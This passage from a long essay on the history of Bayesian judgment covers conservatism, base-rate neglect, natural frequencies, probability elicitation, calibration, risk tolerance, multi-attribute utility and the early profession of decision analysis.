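The probability of a mostly red bag is therefore 29.6/30.6, or about 0.97. Each blue chip cancels a red one, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Four red chips and no blue ones would give the same answer, and so would 52 red and 48 blue.

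Most people find 0.97 surprisingly high. Edwards's 1968 review, *Conservatism in human information processing*, put the typical answer between 0.7 and 0.8. Edwards called this pattern conservatism because people revise their opinions in the right direction and in an orderly way, but not far enough. He estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. For example, an answer of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, which a Bayesian would reach if red led by only 1.3 chips instead of the actual 4.

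Participants remained conservative even when they had more evidence. When 60% of the chips in one bag and 40% in the other were a given colour, drawing 25 more chips of that colour than of the other justified a probability above 0.9999 for the first bag, but participants still gave estimates between 0.80 and 0.90. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism was the same for different priors and for small and large amounts of data, but weaker when each chip was less informative.

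Paying participants for accuracy brought their estimates somewhat closer to Bayes' rule. They came closest when the payment fell in proportion to the distance between their report and the truth. This linear rule is improper because it encourages people to report probabilities more extreme than they believe, which may have offset the participants' caution.

The task simplified an earlier experiment in which students watched dots appear on an imitation radar screen and judged how likely each of four hypotheses was, with all 48 relevant probabilities on display. When Bayes' rule gave 0.95, the students said between 0.50 and 0.75, and when it gave 0.01, they might say 0.15. Edwards had expected the simpler task, with two hypotheses and two colours, to reduce or remove the error, but the error shrank only a little.

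### Three explanations of conservatism

Edwards and his colleagues considered three causes. People may underestimate how much evidence a single chip provides (misperception), judge each chip correctly but combine the evidence badly (misaggregation), or reach the right opinion but avoid stating an extreme number (response bias).

A simple formula describes most participants' answers. They behaved as if they had raised the likelihood ratio $L$ to a power $k$ below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. The answer of 0.75 in the standard case corresponds to a $k$ of about one third. This looks like misperception, as if people thought the 70–30 bag was nearly 50–50, but the formula cannot establish that, because

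$$L_1^k \times L_2^k = (L_1 \times L_2)^k.$$

Someone who understates the strength of each chip's evidence but multiplies the likelihood ratios correctly gives the same answers as someone who judges each chip correctly but understates the strength of the total. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to ask about each piece of evidence separately.

In a 1965 study by Schneider, nurses judged how much more likely each symptom was under one possible state of a patient than under another, and then stated the probabilities of the two states. Multiplying a nurse's own likelihood ratios gave much more extreme odds than the ones she stated. In another experiment, participants supplied their own probabilities for the data under each hypothesis, and their posteriors were still conservative, which is hard to attribute to distrust of the experimenter's figures.

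To test whether response bias caused conservatism, Mary Ann Swain and Edwards had 15 students answer in different ways. Probabilities stop at 1, so a person who has said 0.9 has little room left, whereas odds have no upper limit. With 70–30 bags, students who showed probabilities by dividing 100 washers between two pegs answered as if the bags were 55–45. Those who stated odds aloud answered as if the bags were 56–44, and those who set a pointer on a logarithmic odds scale, as if they were 57–43. The probability scale accounts for some of the conservatism, but not most of it.

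Overall, the evidence favours misaggregation as the main cause, although the nurses' study had no correct answers to compare responses with. This leaves Bayes' rule intact as a standard. It also suggests that people's weakness is limited, since they may be able to judge how strong one piece of evidence is even if they cannot multiply a dozen such judgments in their heads.

### Letting a computer do the multiplication

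Edwards's remedy was the Probabilistic Information Processing system, or PIP. Experts judge the likelihood ratio of each report, and a computer multiplies the prior odds by all the ratios.

According to Ayton and Pascoe's discussion of biased judgment, decision analysts break complex decisions into parts to try to keep people from having to handle too much information at once.

Edwards (1966) describes the main trial in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*. The experimenters invented a world set in 1975 in which six powers might go to war, and spent about ten hours teaching it to students. The 34 who took part then read 18 sets of 60 reports from radar stations, spies and satellites. One report estimated from the output of parachute factories and boot shops that Soviet paratroop units had grown by 20%. The students considered several possible wars, with starting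 odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace for each.

The experimenters had first tried to judge the probability of each report under each hypothesis, and found it impossible. A report that the cake at a diplomatic reception was decorated with candied flowers is more probable than a report of candied edelweiss, though the flowers have nothing to do with war. Such details cancel in a likelihood ratio, so the PIP group judged ratios. Three other groups had to combine the reports themselves:

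| What participants stated after each report | Who combined the reports | Odds on war when PIP reached 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios (PIP) | Computer | 99 to 1 |
| Current odds | Participant | 4.0 to 1 |
| Current probability of war | Participant | 4.6 to 1 |
| Fair price of insurance against war | Participant | 1.9 to 1 |

The groups agreed closely about which way the evidence pointed, but PIP moved more than twice as far as any of the others. Edwards called it at least twice as efficient as its nearest rival. This trial does not justify the word "efficient", because nobody could calculate the correct odds for an invented war, and a system that moves further may be overreacting. A smaller experiment by Lawrence Phillips provides better support, because it used pairs of letters whose true likelihood ratios he could calculate. PIP did far better than people who estimated posterior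 odds directly, and its results were roughly comparable with the correct ones, sometimes more extreme and sometimes less.

Other trials had mixed results. At the System Development Corporation, Kaplan and Newman asked participants to infer from bomb impacts which of three targets an enemy was aiming at. PIP identified the right target sooner than unaided judgment did, but it did slightly worse in a more complicated version of the task. In Edwards's laboratory, PIP's odds moved only about two thirds as far when participants could see the computer's current odds. Some participants apparently chose likelihood ratios to produce the posterior they wanted.

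The multiplication also assumes that the reports are independent given that a hypothesis is true. If two newspapers repeat the same informant's story, with a likelihood ratio of 3, the computer will multiply the odds by 9 when they should only triple. Dependence can also make two facts stronger evidence together than multiplying their separate ratios would suggest. Edwards's example was a murder suspect who is left-handed and a fatal blow struck from behind on the left.

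*The importance of being conservative* argues that unnoticed dependence between pieces of evidence usually makes calculated odds too extreme, and that unreliable data always do. If someone had recorded a random colour for half of the chips, the 8 reds and 4 blues would justify a probability of only 0.84. A habit of discounting evidence may therefore serve people well outside the laboratory. Participants in the poker-chip task could see the draws, so this argument does not excuse their answers, but it is a good reason not to assume that a cautious commander is making the same mistake.

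### "Not Bayesian at all"

In 1967, Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach published *Man as an Intuitive Statistician*, a favourable review of this research. They concluded that probability theory and statistics provide a good first approximation to how people make inferences. People took account of the right variables, changed their opinions in the right direction and judged proportions well. In one experiment that Edwards cites, participants followed the changing probabilities of two flashing lights almost as well as an ideal machine. Psychologists could therefore start from the normative theory and look for small corrections, such as the power $k$.

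Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, then at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, rejected this approach in 1972. They wrote that a person evaluating evidence is not a conservative Bayesian: "he is not Bayesian at all." They proposed that people judge probability by representativeness, meaning how closely a sample resembles the population it may have come from, or a person resembles the typical member of a group.

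This gives a different explanation of the poker-chip results. A sample with two red chips for every blue one resembles a mostly red bag to the same degree whether it contains 12 chips or 1,200. Swain and Edwards had found that, with bags of 60% and 40% red chips, seven of the ten students who answered in odds simply reported the ratio of red chips to blue. For 8 red and 4 blue, that rule gives 2 to 1, when the correct odds are about 5 to 1. But for 3 red and 1 blue, it gives 3 to 1, which is more extreme than the correct 2.25 to 1, so these students were not making a Bayesian calculation and understating the result. Swain and Edwards treated the results as ambiguous and left them out of the analysis.

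Tversky and Kahneman (1973) summarised the programme in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a report for the Office of Naval Research and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, and a version in the journal *Science* the next year made it famous. In one problem, 95 students compared a hospital with about 45 births a day and a smaller one with about 15, and judged which would have more days when over 60% of the babies were boys. Fifty-three said the numbers would be about the same, and the rest divided equally between the two hospitals. The smaller hospital should have such days about 15% of the time, and the larger about 7%.

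### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known evidence was about priors. In an experiment published in 1973, they told participants that psychologists had interviewed 100 engineers and lawyers and written a short description of each. One group learned that 30 were engineers and 70 were lawyers, and the other learned the reverse. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

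Averaged over the descriptions, the first group said 50% and the second 55%. Participants are free to decide for themselves how strongly a description suggests an engineer. If its likelihood ratio is $L$, though, the first group's odds should be $(30/70)L$ and the second group's $(70/30)L$, so the second group's odds should be

$$\frac{70/30}{30/70} \approx 5.4$$

times the first group's. If 50% was right for the first group, the second should have said about 84%.

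The participants understood the proportions, since they correctly answered 30% or 70% when they had no description. But when they learned only that a man was 30, married, childless, able and popular, the median answer in both groups was 50%. The description was irrelevant to his profession, yet it led them to disregard the one relevant fact they had. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

In the taxicab problem, a cab hits someone at night and drives away. Of the city's cabs, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue, and tests show that he identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. Bayes' rule gives

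$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.12}{0.29} \approx 0.41,$$

so the cab was more probably Green. The most common answer is 80%, which is the witness's accuracy. In another version, the companies are the same size but Green cabs cause 85% of the accidents. The numbers are the same, but now they suggest that Green's drivers are careless. People take more notice of them, and the median answer falls to about 60%.

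The taxicab problem is weaker evidence of irrationality than the engineer-lawyer experiment, because a coherent person may reject the proposed prior. She might think, for example, that Blue cabs work mostly at night, or that the witness's error rate depends on which colour he expects. The engineer-lawyer experiment compared two groups who read the same descriptions, so its result does not depend on anyone's view of the right likelihood ratio.

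Kahneman and Tversky kept Bayes' rule as the standard for correct judgment but abandoned it as a description of how people judge, much as others had done with Savage's axioms after the Allais and Ellsberg choices. The practical advice also changed, because a computer could combine people's judgments of single facts if those judgments were good, but if people confuse likelihood with resemblance, the numbers they give it may be wrong.

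### How people can neglect priors and still be conservative

People who neglect priors change their minds too much, and conservative people change them too little. The two findings seem to conflict, but they concern different parts of Bayes' rule. Economists often fit answers with a formula that gives each part its own weight:

$$\text{stated odds} = (\text{prior odds})^a \times L^b.$$

A Bayesian has $a = b = 1$. Conservatism about evidence means that $b$ is below 1, and base-rate neglect means that $a$ is below 1. The averages in the engineer experiment correspond to an $a$ of about 0.12. Benjamin (2018) reviews decades of such experiments in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* and finds evidence for both conservatism and base-rate neglect.

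Someone who gives both parts half their proper weight can make either mistake. Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20:

| Prior | Correct posterior | Posterior with $a = b = 0.5$ | Compared with Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 82% | Moves too little |
| 1% | 17% | 31% | Moves too much |

In the first row the prior odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so neglecting the prior has no effect. Many poker-chip experiments used even priors. When Edwards's laboratory used other priors, participants stated the prior first, and the experimenter corrected any mistakes. This was a sensible way to study how people use the chips as evidence, but it gave them little opportunity to ignore the prior.

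Conservatism about evidence also has exceptions. By 1965 Edwards had noticed that when the data were almost uninformative, participants usually revised their probabilities more than Bayes' rule allowed. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) built a theory around this in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In their theory, people know which way a signal points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat weak signals as stronger than they are and strong signals as weaker. They found this pattern in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets.

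For example, suppose a person is used to chips with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and estimates any other ratio as the geometric mean of 1.5 and the true value. If the bags are split 51–49, drawing one red chip should make her 51% sure that the bag is mostly red, but she says 56%. If they are split 90–10, she should be 90% sure, but she says 79%. No single value of $b$ produces both errors, so Edwards's power rule holds only over a limited range.

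Whether people underreact or overreact to information also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants the same information and asked some questions about a hidden state and others about future outcomes. Participants underreacted when inferring the state and overreacted when forecasting. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, point to the same contrast between laboratory studies of inference and surveys of economic forecasters, who mostly overreact, especially over long horizons.

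This gap is a more serious failure than either error alone. A person who gives the mostly red bag a probability of 75% is committed to a 60% chance that the next chip is red, since $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. If she instead forecasts red with a probability of 75%, her two answers are inconsistent whatever her prior was.

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, attribute some of the variation to limited attention and processing capacity. Their model predicts overreaction in complex environments, and the task with two bags of chips is very simple. Complexity alone does not easily explain Edwards's radar experiment, which had four hypotheses, yet participants were even more conservative than with the chips. The researchers agree that people depart from Bayes' rule systematically, but they have not settled on one rule to replace it.

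### Natural frequencies

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of these errors come from the way experimenters present the problem. People learn about the world by meeting cases one at a time, and the counts they collect already contain the base rate. He called such counts natural frequencies. In the taxicab problem, they describe 100 cabs:

- 15 are Blue, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue.
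- 85 are Green, and he would call 17 of them Blue.

Of the 29 cabs the witness would call Blue, 12 (41%) are Blue. This is still Bayes' rule, but the reader no longer has to multiply by the prior because the count of 12 already includes it.

In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested the idea on 15 problems, including one about breast cancer screening. The share of correct Bayesian solutions rose from 16% with probabilities to 46% with natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis of later studies by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower averages, 4% and 24% respectively. In a 2019 collection, also called *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Weber, Binder and Krauss examined why so many people still fail. They found that many participants turned the natural frequencies back into probabilities, which makes the problem harder again.

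Gigerenzer and two colleagues also repeated the engineer experiment in 1988, letting participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves. These participants gave the base rate much more weight. Those in the original experiment had only the experimenters' word that the descriptions were sampled at random, but the descriptions were invented.

These results support Bayes' rule as a standard, since people reach and accept its answers more often when they can see where the numbers come from. They also give doctors and analysts an easy way to explain evidence. But most people still get the problems wrong, and the method is less natural for a one-off event. A manager applying it to a product launch has to imagine 100 launches and decide how many succeed, which requires the same personal judgment as stating a prior.

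### Bayesian models of the mind

A different reply is that people use Bayes' rule well when their priors come from experience instead of an experimenter. In 2006 the cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict totals from partial information, such as how long a man now aged 18 will live, or how much a film will earn if it has taken $40 million so far. If someone comes across a thing at a random point in its life, then for any total $T$ at least as large as the amount $t$ observed so far, the posterior is

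$$P(T \mid t) \propto \frac{P(T)}{T}.$$

The best guess depends on the shape of the prior. Lifespans cluster around an average, so a Bayesian predicts roughly that average for anyone young. Film earnings have no typical size, because there are many small films and a few enormous ones. If the density of films earning $T$ is proportional to $T^{-1.5}$, the median prediction is always about 1.6 times the earnings so far, or $63 million here.

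Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their priors from real records, so they could not adjust them to fit the answers. People's median predictions followed the Bayesian ones closely for films, lifespans and several other quantities. Most participants knew little about the reigns of pharaohs, and their predictions for these had the right pattern but were too long, which is how a coherent person with a mistaken prior would answer.

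The agreement is in medians over many people. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed in 2008 that a crowd could produce almost the same medians even if each member remembered only a few examples and used a crude rule. The results therefore show that the group as a whole has the information, but they are much weaker evidence that each person has a full prior and updates it.

Researchers later proposed models to explain the errors as well. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed the Bayesian sampler in 2020. In this model, a person estimates an event's probability by imagining a few cases and counting how often the event happens. Because the sample is small, she combines the count with a prior, as Raiffa and Schlaifer's manager combined her opinion with interviews. According to a summary from ISERP, a research institute at Columbia University, the model trades coherence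 for accuracy and accounts for conservatism and several other biases.

Suppose her mind produces cases in the correct proportions, so that about 97% of them have a mostly red bag. If she samples four cases and her prior counts as two more cases, one for each kind of bag, she will on average report $(4 \times 0.97 + 1)/6$, or about 0.81. This model revives response bias as an explanation of conservatism and gives it a rational justification, since an estimate from four cases should be cautious. But when the priors are even, this version of the model always pulls the average answer toward one half, so it cannot explain why people overreact to a nearly worthless chip.

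## Eliciting probabilities, risk attitudes and trade-offs

By the early 1970s psychologists had shown how badly people can misjudge evidence, but a company deciding on a new product still needed a probability of success, and often only its own managers could supply one. Analysts responded by changing how they asked for probabilities. In a 1972 conference paper, Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) described an interview for eliciting them, and they published a revised version in 1975. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint the 1972 text in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Much of the 1972 paper's account of bias comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who worked with the SRI group.

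### The probability interview

The interview has five stages: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying. An analyst might use it, for example, to get a sales manager's probabilities for the first-year sales of a new product.

The analyst first explains what the numbers are for and looks for reasons the manager might distort them. The manager may forecast low so that the actual figure makes her look good, or hide her uncertainty because people expect someone in her job to know. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein recommended discussing these incentives openly. The analyst can also tell the manager that giving a probability distribution does not commit her to anything, although companies often treat a single forecast as a commitment.

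In the structuring stage, they define the quantity so exactly that a clairvoyant could state its value without asking for clarification. The price of wheat in 1974 fails this test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which wheat, on which day and at which exchange. The manager also chooses the unit she normally thinks in, so that she doesn't have to make conversions.

Conditioning is meant to expose the shortcuts she uses. The analyst asks what she is basing her judgment on, which is often last year's sales or the current business plan. People tend to adjust too little from a starting number, a bias called anchoring, so he asks her to invent scenarios that would lead to extremely high or low sales. He also asks what she is taking for granted. If she has assumed there will be no strike, he can ask her, or someone who knows more about labour relations, for the probability of one.

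The analyst asks for numbers only after that. He starts with the extremes rather than the most likely figure, which would become an anchor for everything that follows. He asks what could push sales beyond those extremes. For the values in between, he uses a probability wheel, a disk with a red sector, a blue sector and a fixed pointer.

He offers her two bets with the same prize. One pays if sales are below 5,000 units, and the other pays if the disk stops with the pointer on red. If she prefers the disk when it is half red, he shrinks the red sector. If she prefers the sales bet at 30% red and can't choose between the bets at 40%, her probability of sales below 5,000 is 0.4. Because the prizes are equal, her attitude to risk cannot distort this answer. An outside stake such as a sales bonus still can, as it can with scoring rules.

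The wheel works for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, since people have trouble comparing thin sectors. For rarer events, the analyst can compare the event to one such as ten heads in a row, which has a probability of about one in a thousand.

He plots each answer on a graph without showing her a pattern to follow, and fits a curve through the points. He then checks the curve by offering her pairs of bets that should be equally attractive if it describes her beliefs. If she clearly prefers one bet in a pair, they go back and revise. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein wanted three to five such checks, and thought it dangerous for anyone, even a trained statistician, to assign a distribution without an analyst present.

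McNamee and Celona (2008) still teach the same five stages in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*. But the procedure's long use does not show that it produces accurate distributions, and the 1972 paper left accuracy and calibration for later work.

### Ranges that are too narrow

The best-known measurements of accuracy come from Harvard. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which dates from 1969, Alpert and Raiffa (2013) examined how well untrained people assess distributions for unknown quantities. Their students gave ranges for figures such as the number of cars imported into the United States.

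A person's middle-50% range runs from a value she thinks has a 25% chance of being too high to one she thinks has a 25% chance of being too low, so half the true values should fall inside such ranges. Alpert and Raiffa, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), reported that twice as many fell outside as inside. People did worse at the extremes, where more than 40% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. When people were asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, 38% still fell outside.

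Raiffa recalled that the middle-50% ranges given by experts he and Schlaifer had questioned in companies also captured only about a third of the true values. The students' unfamiliarity with the questions therefore does not explain the error.

In the mid-1970s E. C. Capen, of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, asked more than 1,200 members of a petroleum engineers' society to give ranges for ten quantities, such as the length of the Amazon. Some groups were asked for ranges that were 98% certain to contain the answer, and others for ranges with only a 30% chance of containing it. People missed about 68% of the questions on average, whichever probability they were given. They apparently gave whatever range seemed reasonable to them, regardless of the probability. Capen also asked 33 people to estimate the number of beans in a jar, which didn't require them to remember anything. The jar held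 951 beans, and only 12 of their 90% ranges included that number.

### What training and feedback changed

Alpert and Raiffa showed students their scores, explained the problem and tested them again. The share of true values outside the students' 98% ranges fell from 34% to 19%, and the share inside their middle-50% ranges rose from 34% to 44%. This was a large improvement, but true values still fell outside the 98% ranges more than nine times as often as they should have.

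Other trainers ran into a similar limit. According to Capen, SRI's analysts gave business executives repeated quizzes, some based on their own company's annual report. The executives' ranges should have contained 98% of the answers, but they contained about 50% at first and never more than about 70% after practice. A warning without practice helped less. Capen told 143 people in New Orleans how narrow everyone else's ranges had been, but their own ranges, which should have missed 10% of the answers, still missed 55%.

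*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the research and found that weather forecasters were the main exception. Forecasters state probabilities daily and soon learn what happened, though the review could not tell whether this experience, their instructions or the kind of quantity explained their success. An oil geologist, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether an estimate was right. What people learn in training may also be specific to the task. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that it carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

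An analyst can instead correct the ranges by arithmetic. Capen suggested writing down a range without thinking about its probability, assuming it has a 40% chance of being right, and widening it to reach the desired probability. For a bell-shaped distribution, this makes a 90% range about three times as wide as the original. Applied to the bean ranges, the correction would have produced ranges that contained the true number in 25 of 33 cases. No fixed correction suits everyone. Someone who already gives wide ranges will end up with ranges too wide to be useful, and someone who knows the correction is coming may narrow hers.

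When a quantity can be broken into parts, estimating the parts separately seems a better remedy. Three people estimated the jar's dimensions and how tightly the beans were packed, then used a computer to combine the uncertainties. All three of their ranges contained the right number. Three cases are weak evidence, but the method lets the calculation include each source of error instead of relying on one person to imagine them all.

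### Panels of experts and language models

When a decision depends on several experts, the analyst also has to combine their answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method in which the analyst first tests the experts on questions from their field whose answers the analyst already knows. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity. If she is calibrated, 5% of the true values will fall below her lowest percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above her highest. Experts who come close to this pattern with narrow ranges get more weight on the questions the decision depends on.

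In most published comparisons, these weights have done better than a simple average, though the advantage shrinks when researchers score the panel on questions they did not use to set the weights. The method can give more weight to experts who know more without assuming that the most eminent expert knows the most. But it depends on finding test questions that resemble the real one, which is hardest for an unprecedented event.

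Researchers have also tried language models as the experts. In *AutoElicit* (2025), Alexander Capstick and colleagues asked a language model for priors on the parameters of simple predictive models. When labelled data were scarce, these priors gave substantially lower prediction error than uninformative ones. The same year, Michael Riegler and colleagues asked three language models for priors about heart disease and the strength of concrete. The models got the direction of every effect right, but their more informative priors were often too confident, much like Raiffa's experts. Tests on public data are also weaker evidence because a model may have seen the data, or papers about them, during training.

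### Certainty equivalents and risk tolerance

To advise a company on whether to accept a gamble, an analyst needs the gamble's certainty equivalent as well as its probabilities. Ronald Howard of Stanford defined the certainty equivalent in a 1970 paper as the lowest price at which a person would sell the gamble if she owned it. Someone who would sell an even chance of $500 for $150, but no less, has a certainty equivalent of $150. The gamble is worth $250 on average, and the $100 difference is her risk premium.

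A full utility curve takes many questions. Howard showed that one further assumption reduces it to a single number. Suppose that adding the same sum to every prize in a gamble always raises its certainty equivalent by that sum. If an even chance of $0 or $100 is worth $25 to her, an even chance of $100 or $200 must be worth $125. Howard proved that the ratio $u''(x)/u'(x)$ must then be the same at every $x$, which leaves only straight lines and exponential curves. For a person who dislikes risk,

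$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-x/R},$$

where $R$ is her risk tolerance, in dollars. A larger $R$ means that she minds risk less. To estimate it, an analyst can look for the sum $R$ at which she would just accept an even chance of winning $R$ or losing half of $R$. The certainty equivalent of a gamble with prizes $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$ is

$$CE = -R \,\ln \sum_i p_i\, e^{-x_i/R}.$$

Consider again the company that can launch a product with a 40% chance of gaining $5 million and a 60% chance of losing $3 million. With a risk tolerance of $10 million, the sum is $0.4e^{-0.5} + 0.6e^{0.3} = 1.0525$, and the certainty equivalent is $-10 \ln 1.0525$, or about −$0.51 million. The table also gives the results for a company ten times as tolerant, and for the test market that is right 80% of the time:

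| Risk tolerance | Launch now | With a free test market | Most it should pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | −$0.51 million | $0.88 million | $0.88 million |
| $100 million | $0.12 million | $1.20 million | $1.08 million |
| Unlimited (expected money only) | $0.20 million | $1.24 million | $1.04 million |

Without the test, the more cautious company should stay out and the other should launch, with the decision changing at a risk tolerance of about $38 million. Caution can raise or lower the value of information. The company with a tolerance of $100 million would pay more for the test than one that cares only about expected money, because the test also reduces its risk. The more cautious company would pay less, because it can already avoid the risk by staying out.

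The exponential curve is convenient, but people's answers do not always fit it. Howard gives the example of a man who values an even chance of $100 at $25, and an even chance of $25 at $10. A risk tolerance of about $41 matches both answers closely. But he also values an even chance of $400 at $100, whereas with a tolerance of $41, an even chance of any prize, however large, is worth at most about $28. The exponential is therefore safest over a limited range of prizes, and a company that has grown much richer should ask the questions again.

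### Several aims at once

Decision makers rarely care only about money. Raiffa spent the summer of 1964 at RAND, a research institute that advised the US government, and found that its reports often neglected competing objectives in favor of those that could be measured. He began a theory of utility for several attributes, which he and his student Ralph Keeney developed in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

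Asking a person for the utility of every combination of attributes would take far too long, so Keeney and Raiffa looked for conditions that let an analyst assess each attribute separately. Preferential independence requires that a person's trade-offs between any two attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. An airport planner's preferences violate this condition if she would pay more to shorten the journey to a busy airport than to a quiet one. Utility independence requires that a person's preferences among gambles on one attribute don't depend on the fixed levels of the others.

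If these conditions hold throughout, her utility takes one of two forms. Let $u_i$ run from 0 at the worst level of attribute $i$ to 1 at the best. In the additive form,

$$u = k_1u_1 + k_2u_2 + \dots + k_nu_n, \qquad k_1 + \dots + k_n = 1.$$

This requires an extra condition, that she cares only about the probabilities for each attribute separately. She must not mind, for example, whether good results on cost and noise come together or apart. If she does mind, the form is multiplicative:

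$$1 + Ku = (1 + Kk_1u_1)(1 + Kk_2u_2)\cdots(1 + Kk_nu_n).$$

Setting every attribute to its best level gives an equation for $K$. If the $k_i$ add up to more than 1, $K$ is negative, and doing well on one attribute makes success on another less important to her. If they add up to less than 1, $K$ is positive, and doing well on one makes success on another more important.

Keeney and Raiffa's main worked case was Mexico City's airport. In 1971 the Ministry of Public Works asked Keeney and Richard de Neufville to help it choose between enlarging the existing airport at Texcoco and building a new one at Zumpango, some 25 miles north of the city. Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions. Officials supplied probabilities for how each plan would perform on six attributes, and answered questions that determined the following constants:

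| Attribute | $k_i$ |
|---|---|
| Cost | 0.48 |
| Capacity | 0.60 |
| Access time | 0.10 |
| People killed or seriously injured per accident | 0.35 |
| People displaced | 0.18 |
| People exposed to high noise | 0.18 |

The 0.60 means that the officials were indifferent between an airport with the best capacity and the worst level of everything else, and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best level on all six attributes and a 40% chance of the worst. The constants add up to 1.89, which rules out the additive form, and $K$ is about −0.88. With the other attributes at their worst, the best cost gives a utility of 0.48, the best capacity 0.60, and both together 0.83, instead of the 1.08 that the additive form would give. The officials would therefore rather be sure of succeeding on one of the two than take an even chance of both or neither.

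A small constant for access time, such as 0.10, means that the difference between the longest and shortest journeys under consideration mattered less than the differences in cost or capacity, not that access time is unimportant in general. If the range of journey times had been wider, the constant should have been larger.

The calculations favoured Zumpango, but they compared complete plans for the rest of the century, while the government only had to decide what to do next. A second, less formal analysis took account of flexibility and politics, and the ministry shifted from favouring a full commitment to Zumpango to favouring development in phases. The government kept using the old airport, and a civilian airport opened near Zumpango only in 2022. The study made the ministry's reasoning explicit, but its trade-offs were those of the ministry's own officials, and the theory did not require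 residents under the flight paths to share them.

### Do the questions create the preferences?

All these methods assume that a person already has preferences for the analyst to find. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported evidence against this. They used pairs of bets like a 97% chance of $4 and a 31% chance of $16. Many people who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one. The pattern also appeared among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. This is a direct problem for Howard's definition, because a person's selling prices may rank two gambles differently from her choices. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question makes prominent. If so, an analyst who asks only for prices helps to produce the answer he records.

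Raiffa and Schlaifer's practice suggests a reply. They habitually asked experts the question both ways and confronted them with any inconsistency, which Raiffa said was meant to make them think harder. Experts also gave better-calibrated answers when questions were worded in terms of total assets rather than gains and losses.

Howard's example shows how confronting someone with his own answers can expose an inconsistency. The same man's answers about even chances implied that he would be indifferent between a sure $40 and a 75% chance of $100. Asked directly, he said the chance would have to be 80%. Since he agrees that a better chance of the same prize is preferable, he can't keep both answers, but the axioms don't determine which one he should change.

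This reply defends elicitation as a way to make up one's mind, but it weakens the claim that elicitation is a measurement, because two analysts could lead the same client to two different sets of consistent answers. Spetzler accepted a similar view when he developed a risk policy for a large company in the 1960s. He interviewed 36 executives, fitted a curve to each one's answers, and settled on a form of curve whose adjusted answers the executives preferred to their original ones. The top policy makers then negotiated a common curve over two sessions. Spetzler presented it as a policy and did not claim to have discovered the company's true attitude to risk.

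How much the construction matters depends on the decision. Barclay, Brown and Kelly (1977), in *Handbook for Decision Analysis*, point out that an explicit model makes it easy to see whether a disagreement affects the recommended act. An analyst can check a client's conflicting answers in the same way. If the launch company's risk tolerance is $60 million under one wording and $100 million under another, the company should launch either way. If the answers are $30 million and $60 million, the decision depends on the wording, and the analyst should tell the client so instead of averaging the two.

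## Decision analysis as a profession

An analyst who can elicit probabilities, risk tolerance and trade-offs still needs a way to get from a client's half-formed problem to a recommendation. Ronald Howard, an engineer known for his work on Markov decision processes (models of repeated choices in which each choice affects the chances of what happens next), supplied one. *The Resistible Rise of Bayesian Thinking in Management* (Cabantous and Gond, 2015) traces his interest in applied decision theory to a course at a General Electric nuclear power station. An engineer on the course described a problem and asked whether anything in the course could help solve it. Howard offered to help, and the two men worked on it for eight months.

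Howard's 1966 paper, *Decision Analysis: Applied Decision Theory*, gave the field its name. Raiffa credits it as the first published paper to use the term, though the foreword to Howard and Matheson's collection dates the term to 1963. Howard defined decision analysis as a field of study and a profession, meant to bring "logical illumination" to people's decisions. He and James Matheson complained that people who equated it with decision trees were confusing surgery with the scalpel. In a real analysis, most of the effort goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results, which Raiffa later regretted neglecting in his own book. Howard also brought in systems analysis, which models large systems with many interacting parts, so that the theory could handle large engineering and business problems.

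In the mid-1960s Howard and Matheson set up a group at SRI to work on clients' decisions. Carl Spetzler told Cabantous and Gond that the group could not have advanced the state of the art without trying to solve big problems. The group ran a doctoral programme with Stanford's Department of Engineering-Economic Systems, and students in the programme spent a year as interns in companies. Spetzler developed SRI's probability interview during his own internship, at Standard Oil of Indiana.

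### The decision analysis cycle

In a 1968 paper, *The Foundations of Decision Analysis*, Howard divided the procedure into deterministic, probabilistic and informational phases, after which the client either acts or gathers more information.

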